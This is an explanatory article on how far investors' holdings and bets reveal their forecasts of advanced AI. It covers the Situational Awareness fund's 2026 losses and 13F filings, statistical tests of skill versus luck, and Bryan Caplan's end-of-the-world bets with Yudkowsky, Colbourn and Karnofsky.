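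In this example the fund fails exactly when the share price reaches $75, so anyone already following the price learns nothing more from the fund's collapse. How much the fall to $75 lowers the chance that the price will still triple depends on when it happens. The chance drops from 50% to 41% if the price reaches $75 after three months, and to 12% if it does so after two years, because the price would then have to quadruple in the remaining year.

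These figures are about the share price, and a wipe-out is even weaker evidence about whether AI will arrive on time. Suppose the price has a 40% chance of tripling if AI arrives on time and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A wipe-out at 4x leverage then lowers the chance of AI arriving on time from 50% to 47%.

The wider market in July 2026 also gave little sign that investors had changed their minds about AI. Varma calculated that between June 30 and July 29 the S&P 500 fell 2.3% and Nvidia fell 5%, while the Situational Awareness fund's main holdings fell by a third or more. An index that tracks the returns from buying recent winners and shorting recent losers fell 17.4% in four days, its worst four-day fall on record. Investors were abandoning popular trades, including many that the fund held.

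### Do high returns mean the investor has foresight?

Before July, many people had drawn the opposite conclusion. The podcaster Tim Ferriss called Aschenbrenner "as close to clairvoyant as you could possibly be." Varma argues that the fund's returns could equally have come from skill, luck, borrowed money in a rising market, or access to private shares such as Anthropic's.

An investor could have made a similar gain by buying the main chip index with borrowed money. The index rose 106% between the end of 2025 and its peak on June 22, 2026. An investor who put in $1 of their own money and $3 of borrowed money would have had $5.24 at the peak after repaying the loan, before interest, if no lender had sold the position along the way. That gain of 424% is close to the 439% that the fund reported for the first half of the year. The fund didn't make its money this way, since it held different shares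 and had bought protection against a fall in chip stocks. But the size of its gain doesn't show that the manager had any skill at choosing shares.

Luck could also explain the return. Among 100 funds with no edge and 4x leverage, about three would do as well over half a year, and those three would attract most of the attention and new clients.

To distinguish skill from luck, statisticians compare the average return with its margin of error. After *T* years, the standard error of the average yearly return is σ/√*T*, where σ is the volatility. The number of standard errors between an edge of μ and zero is the t-statistic:

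*t* = (μ/σ) × √*T*.

The first part, edge divided by volatility, is the Sharpe ratio. Leverage multiplies edge and volatility equally, so borrowing makes returns larger without making them stronger evidence. Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2.

| Investment | Edge | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Years to reach a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, in Thorp's example | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 36 |
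| AI portfolio with a modest edge | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 25 |
| AI portfolio, in Brown's example | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 6 |
| A superb fund | 20% | 10% | 2 | 1 |

Even after that many years, an investor with a real edge has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because luck is as likely to push the result below 2 as above it.

Richard Craib estimated the Situational Awareness fund's volatility at 150% a year. If that is right, the fund's reported returns from the start of 2025 to June 2026 have a t-statistic of about 2.4, which appears statistically significant. Including July's return lowers it to about 1.8, which is inconclusive.

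A t-statistic of 2.4 would show only that the fund beat cash, which almost everyone who owned chip shares did. To detect skill at choosing shares, we would have to subtract the return on AI shares in general. If 30 points of a 40% edge over cash come from the general rise, and the other 10 points have a volatility of 25%, the manager's own choices have a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, and it would take 25 years to confirm that skill.

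The formula also fails for strategies that make steady profits and occasionally lose almost everything. Varma gives the example of XIV, an investment that gained when share prices were calm. On February 5, 2018, it fell 96%, while the S&P 500 fell only 4.1%. Its record up to the day before would have greatly overstated its edge, because it didn't include such a loss.

A long record would be better evidence if it included gains while AI shares were falling, or profits from several unrelated forecasts. Checking an investor's dated predictions about the technology tests the forecast more directly than checking the investor's returns. Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's essay in this way.

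### What a 13F filing leaves out

Investors also try to work out what a manager believes from 13F filings. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), managers who control at least $100 million of qualifying securities, mostly US-listed shares and options on them, must file within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The filings leave out shares that trade only on foreign exchanges, short positions and options the manager has sold. So a manager who owns $100 million of a company's shares and has also shorted $100 million of them reports a $100 million holding, despite having no overall stake in the price.

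Press reports had exaggerated Burry's Palantir bet because managers report options at the value of the shares they cover. The same rule caused confusion in May 2026, when Situational Awareness disclosed $13.7 billion of positions held on March 31. According to Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F Quarterly Investment Disclosure* (2026), $8.46 billion of that was put options, mostly on chipmakers. The puts included $2 billion on a chip-share fund and $1.6 billion on Nvidia.

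Many readers of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 13F filing for the first quarter of 2026 saw a huge bet against AI hardware. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) called it an "$8.5B Bet Against AI Chips", and Beliūnas (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI's Aschenbrenner Bet $5.5B on AI Chips*, described the fund as "62% short semiconductors". IBTimes UK's *Ex-OpenAI Insider Leopold Aschenbrenner Shorts Nvidia and Oracle* attributed the positions to a belief that enthusiasm for AI chips might be premature.

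The filing did not include the options' strike prices or expiry dates, which determine how large the bet was. The table shows prices for two sets of puts that would look identical in a 13F, calculated using the Black-Scholes formula with 50% volatility.

| Puts covering $8.46 billion of shares | Cost | Short position that would gain as much from a small fall |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, strike price 30% below the share price | $60 million | $0.5 billion |
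| One year, strike price equal to the share price | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |

The puts may also have been protection. A manager who expects hardware shares to triple, but fears a margin call along the way, has good reason to buy puts on similar shares. ForkLog's *Aschenbrenner's picks and shovels* (2026) cites a blogger who thought the puts were a short-term hedge against an escalation with Iran. ForkLog itself favored the explanation that Aschenbrenner thought chipmakers were too expensive but other AI infrastructure was not. Either explanation is compatible with expecting advanced AI by 2027.

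The fund's positions in Micron show how risky it is to infer investors' beliefs from their holdings. The 2025 figures come from Kyars (2026), who reconstructed the fund's history from public filings.

| Date | Micron positions in the fund's filing |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Puts on $50 million of shares |
| December 31, 2025 | None |
| March 31, 2026 | Puts on $584 million and calls on $422 million |
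| June 30, 2026 | $5.6 billion, on the side of a rising price |
| September 30, 2026 | None |

Aschenbrenner's forecasts for AI barely changed during that year. Richmond (2026) noted in *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* that the fund had sharply increased its Micron and Sandisk stakes between April and June, while many readers were still discussing its bet against chips.

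A fund can make large trades between filings that the filings don't show. The fund's stake in the data center company Core Scientific rose from 8 million shares in June 2025 to 20 million in September. Kyars examined a separate filing that listed daily trades and found that the fund had sold 1.6 million shares on August 20 before buying again.

The most misleading gap was in private companies. The fund already owned its Anthropic stake when ForkLog wrote in May 2026 that Aschenbrenner was not buying AI developers such as Anthropic. Fortune (2026) had also suggested in March that the fund was mainly betting on electricity and computing power. Kyars found that the filing for the end of 2025 listed $5.5 billion of positions, while the fund had reported gross assets of $9.3 billion in another document. Almost 30% of the listed amount was options, so the shares that outsiders could see made up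 only about 42% of gross assets.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) reports that the holdings fell from $20.24 billion to $1.58 billion in the filing for September 30. The fund sold because of its lenders, though the filing alone might have suggested that Aschenbrenner had lost faith in AI. Eight days after filing, he told clients to expect superintelligence in 2028.

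Even a complete list of a fund's holdings would partly reflect how its manager gets paid. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, a friend of Aschenbrenner, told Fortune (2025) that he was "literally putting my money where my mouth is." But people connected with the firm owned only about 4% of the fund in early 2026, according to Kyars. If a manager owns 4% of a fund and also receives 20% of the clients' gains, the manager gets about $23 when the fund makes $100 and loses $4 when it loses $100. An even-money bet with a 15% chance of success would break even for the manager, although it would be terrible for the clients. A manager's reputation and future fees are reasons to be more careful, but we can't tell from the holdings alone how much more careful they make the manager.

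### Why don't believers bet everything?

Some critics judge people for not betting on their beliefs. The blog Strange Loop Canon traces one version of this challenge to the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked why people who expect AI to end the world don't act on that belief in the market. According to the blog, believers commonly reply either that they bought Nvidia shares and got rich or that nobody can trade on such an unprecedented event.

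The second reply doesn't answer a version of the challenge that involves no trading. Someone who expects to die in an AI catastrophe could take out a long loan and spend the money now. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), the economist Bryan Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be doing this on a large scale. He thinks pessimists obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

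How much a pessimist should borrow depends on the interest rate and on how sure they are. Suppose someone values spending now and in ten years equally. A ten-year loan at 3% above inflation is worth taking if the chance of never having to repay is above 26%. At 10% above inflation, which is closer to what a person without collateral might pay, the chance has to be above 61%. Someone who thinks there is a 30% risk of extinction has little reason to borrow heavily, since they will probably have to repay. Someone who claims to be 90% sure would find it much harder to explain why they don't borrow heavily, although few banks would lend them very much.

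Investors who expect AI to make some companies extremely valuable may still hold modest positions, because the Kelly rule and the risk of ruin limit how much anyone should stake. The same position can also reflect very different forecasts. With 50% volatility, an investor who expects a 40% edge and has a risk aversion of 4 should put 40% of their wealth into AI shares, and so should one who expects a 10% edge and has a risk aversion of 1.

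Another answer concerns what money will be worth after transformative AI. It will be worth nothing if everyone dies, and it could be worth little if AI makes most things very cheap. But someone who has lost their job to AI might need money more than before, so some people may hold AI shares as insurance.

Suppose transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within the period, and AI shares triple if it does and halve if it doesn't. The next table shows how much a dollar in shares and a dollar in cash are worth on average to people with different expectations about life afterwards.

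| Usefulness of a dollar after transformative AI, compared with a dollar without it | $1 in AI shares | $1 in cash |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as useful | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Equally useful | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Three times as useful | 4.75 | 2.00 |

Everyone in the table has the same timeline forecast and expects the same share prices, but the person in the top row should prefer cash. In this example, shares are the better choice only if a dollar after transformative AI is at least a quarter as useful as a dollar without it. A donor trying to prevent an AI disaster has a similar problem, because profits that arrive after the disaster can't help prevent it.

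Many believers in AI have a large stake in it through their jobs. A researcher might have $200,000 in savings and expect future pay worth $1 million from an AI company, much of it in shares. If the researcher wants half of this total wealth to depend on AI, the job already exceeds that limit, and the savings should go into something else. A translator who expects AI to take over the work stands to lose income, and might want to own AI shares to offset the loss. Someone who saw only their savings would think the translator believed in AI more than the researcher did.

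These answers explain why believers might hold ordinary-looking portfolios, but they also make it hard to prove whether anyone is sincere. The challenge still has some force against people who claim near-certainty, have no job in AI and have not changed how they save or borrow.

### The Caplan and Yudkowsky bet

An ordinary bet on the end of the world is pointless for the pessimist, because nobody will be around to pay if they win. In January 2017, Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone, solved this by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then, under the terms he published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with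 Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

The bet works like a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. Doubling the money in 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, so Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He has been right so far, with the 10-year real yield at 2.95% in late 2026.

What we can infer from the bet about Yudkowsky's beliefs also depends on the interest rate at which he could have borrowed elsewhere. If that rate was 5.5% above inflation, he could have accepted these terms without expecting any catastrophe, but if it was 3% above inflation, the bet made financial sense only if he put the chance of a catastrophe before 2030 above about 27%.

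But Yudkowsky may have accepted the bet for reasons other than money. Caplan had won all of his earlier public bets, and according to the bet's terms, Yudkowsky was trying to use that streak to save the world. The sum was also too small to matter much to either of them. A pessimist gains from such a bet only by spending the money, which makes it harder to repay if the world survives.

In 2026, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made the same bet with Caplan, who wrote that nobody else had tried to until then. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives to 2030. Less than four years remained, so Caplan's return would be at least 19% a year. Someone who could borrow at 3% should take Colbourn's side only if they think the chance of a catastrophe in that period is above about 44%. Colbourn's bet is therefore much stronger evidence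 of a belief that catastrophe is near than Yudkowsky's, even though both promised to repay twice what they received.

Caplan also has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who works on AI risk, about whether AI will transform the economy. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains that Karnofsky expects dramatic changes but is unsure whether they will be good or bad. He wins $5,000 if extreme changes occur by the end of 2044, such as world output reaching at least four times an earlier level. Changes in share prices can't end this bet early. But if Karnofsky wins because the world has become much richer, the $5,000 will probably matter less to him than it would today.

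### Which positions would be informative?

The best evidence of investors' forecasts would be large bets of their own money on something that pays only if AI arrives by a certain date. The price they accept would put a lower bound on the probability they assign to that outcome. If someone pays $20 for a contract that returns $100 when AI passes a stated test by 2028, and wants only to make money, they must think the chance is above 20%. For this inference to hold, the contract should pay while money is still useful, and the buyer should have no other position that offsets it.

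A large, long-term loan is similarly informative if the borrower has spent the money and will struggle to repay it. It suggests they expect either catastrophe or great wealth, though it can't show which. Someone who borrows the same amount to buy a house reveals much less, because they could sell the house to repay the loan.

A change in an investor's position can reveal more about their forecast than the position's size does. Suppose someone raises their AI shares from 20% to 40% of their wealth, while their job, their attitude to risk and the shares' volatility stay the same. By the Kelly formula, they now expect twice the edge, however risk-averse they are. If they did this the day after a new AI model came out, they probably changed their mind because of the model. But a quarterly filing would not show the date of the purchase, and someone investing only their own savings would not have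 to file at all.
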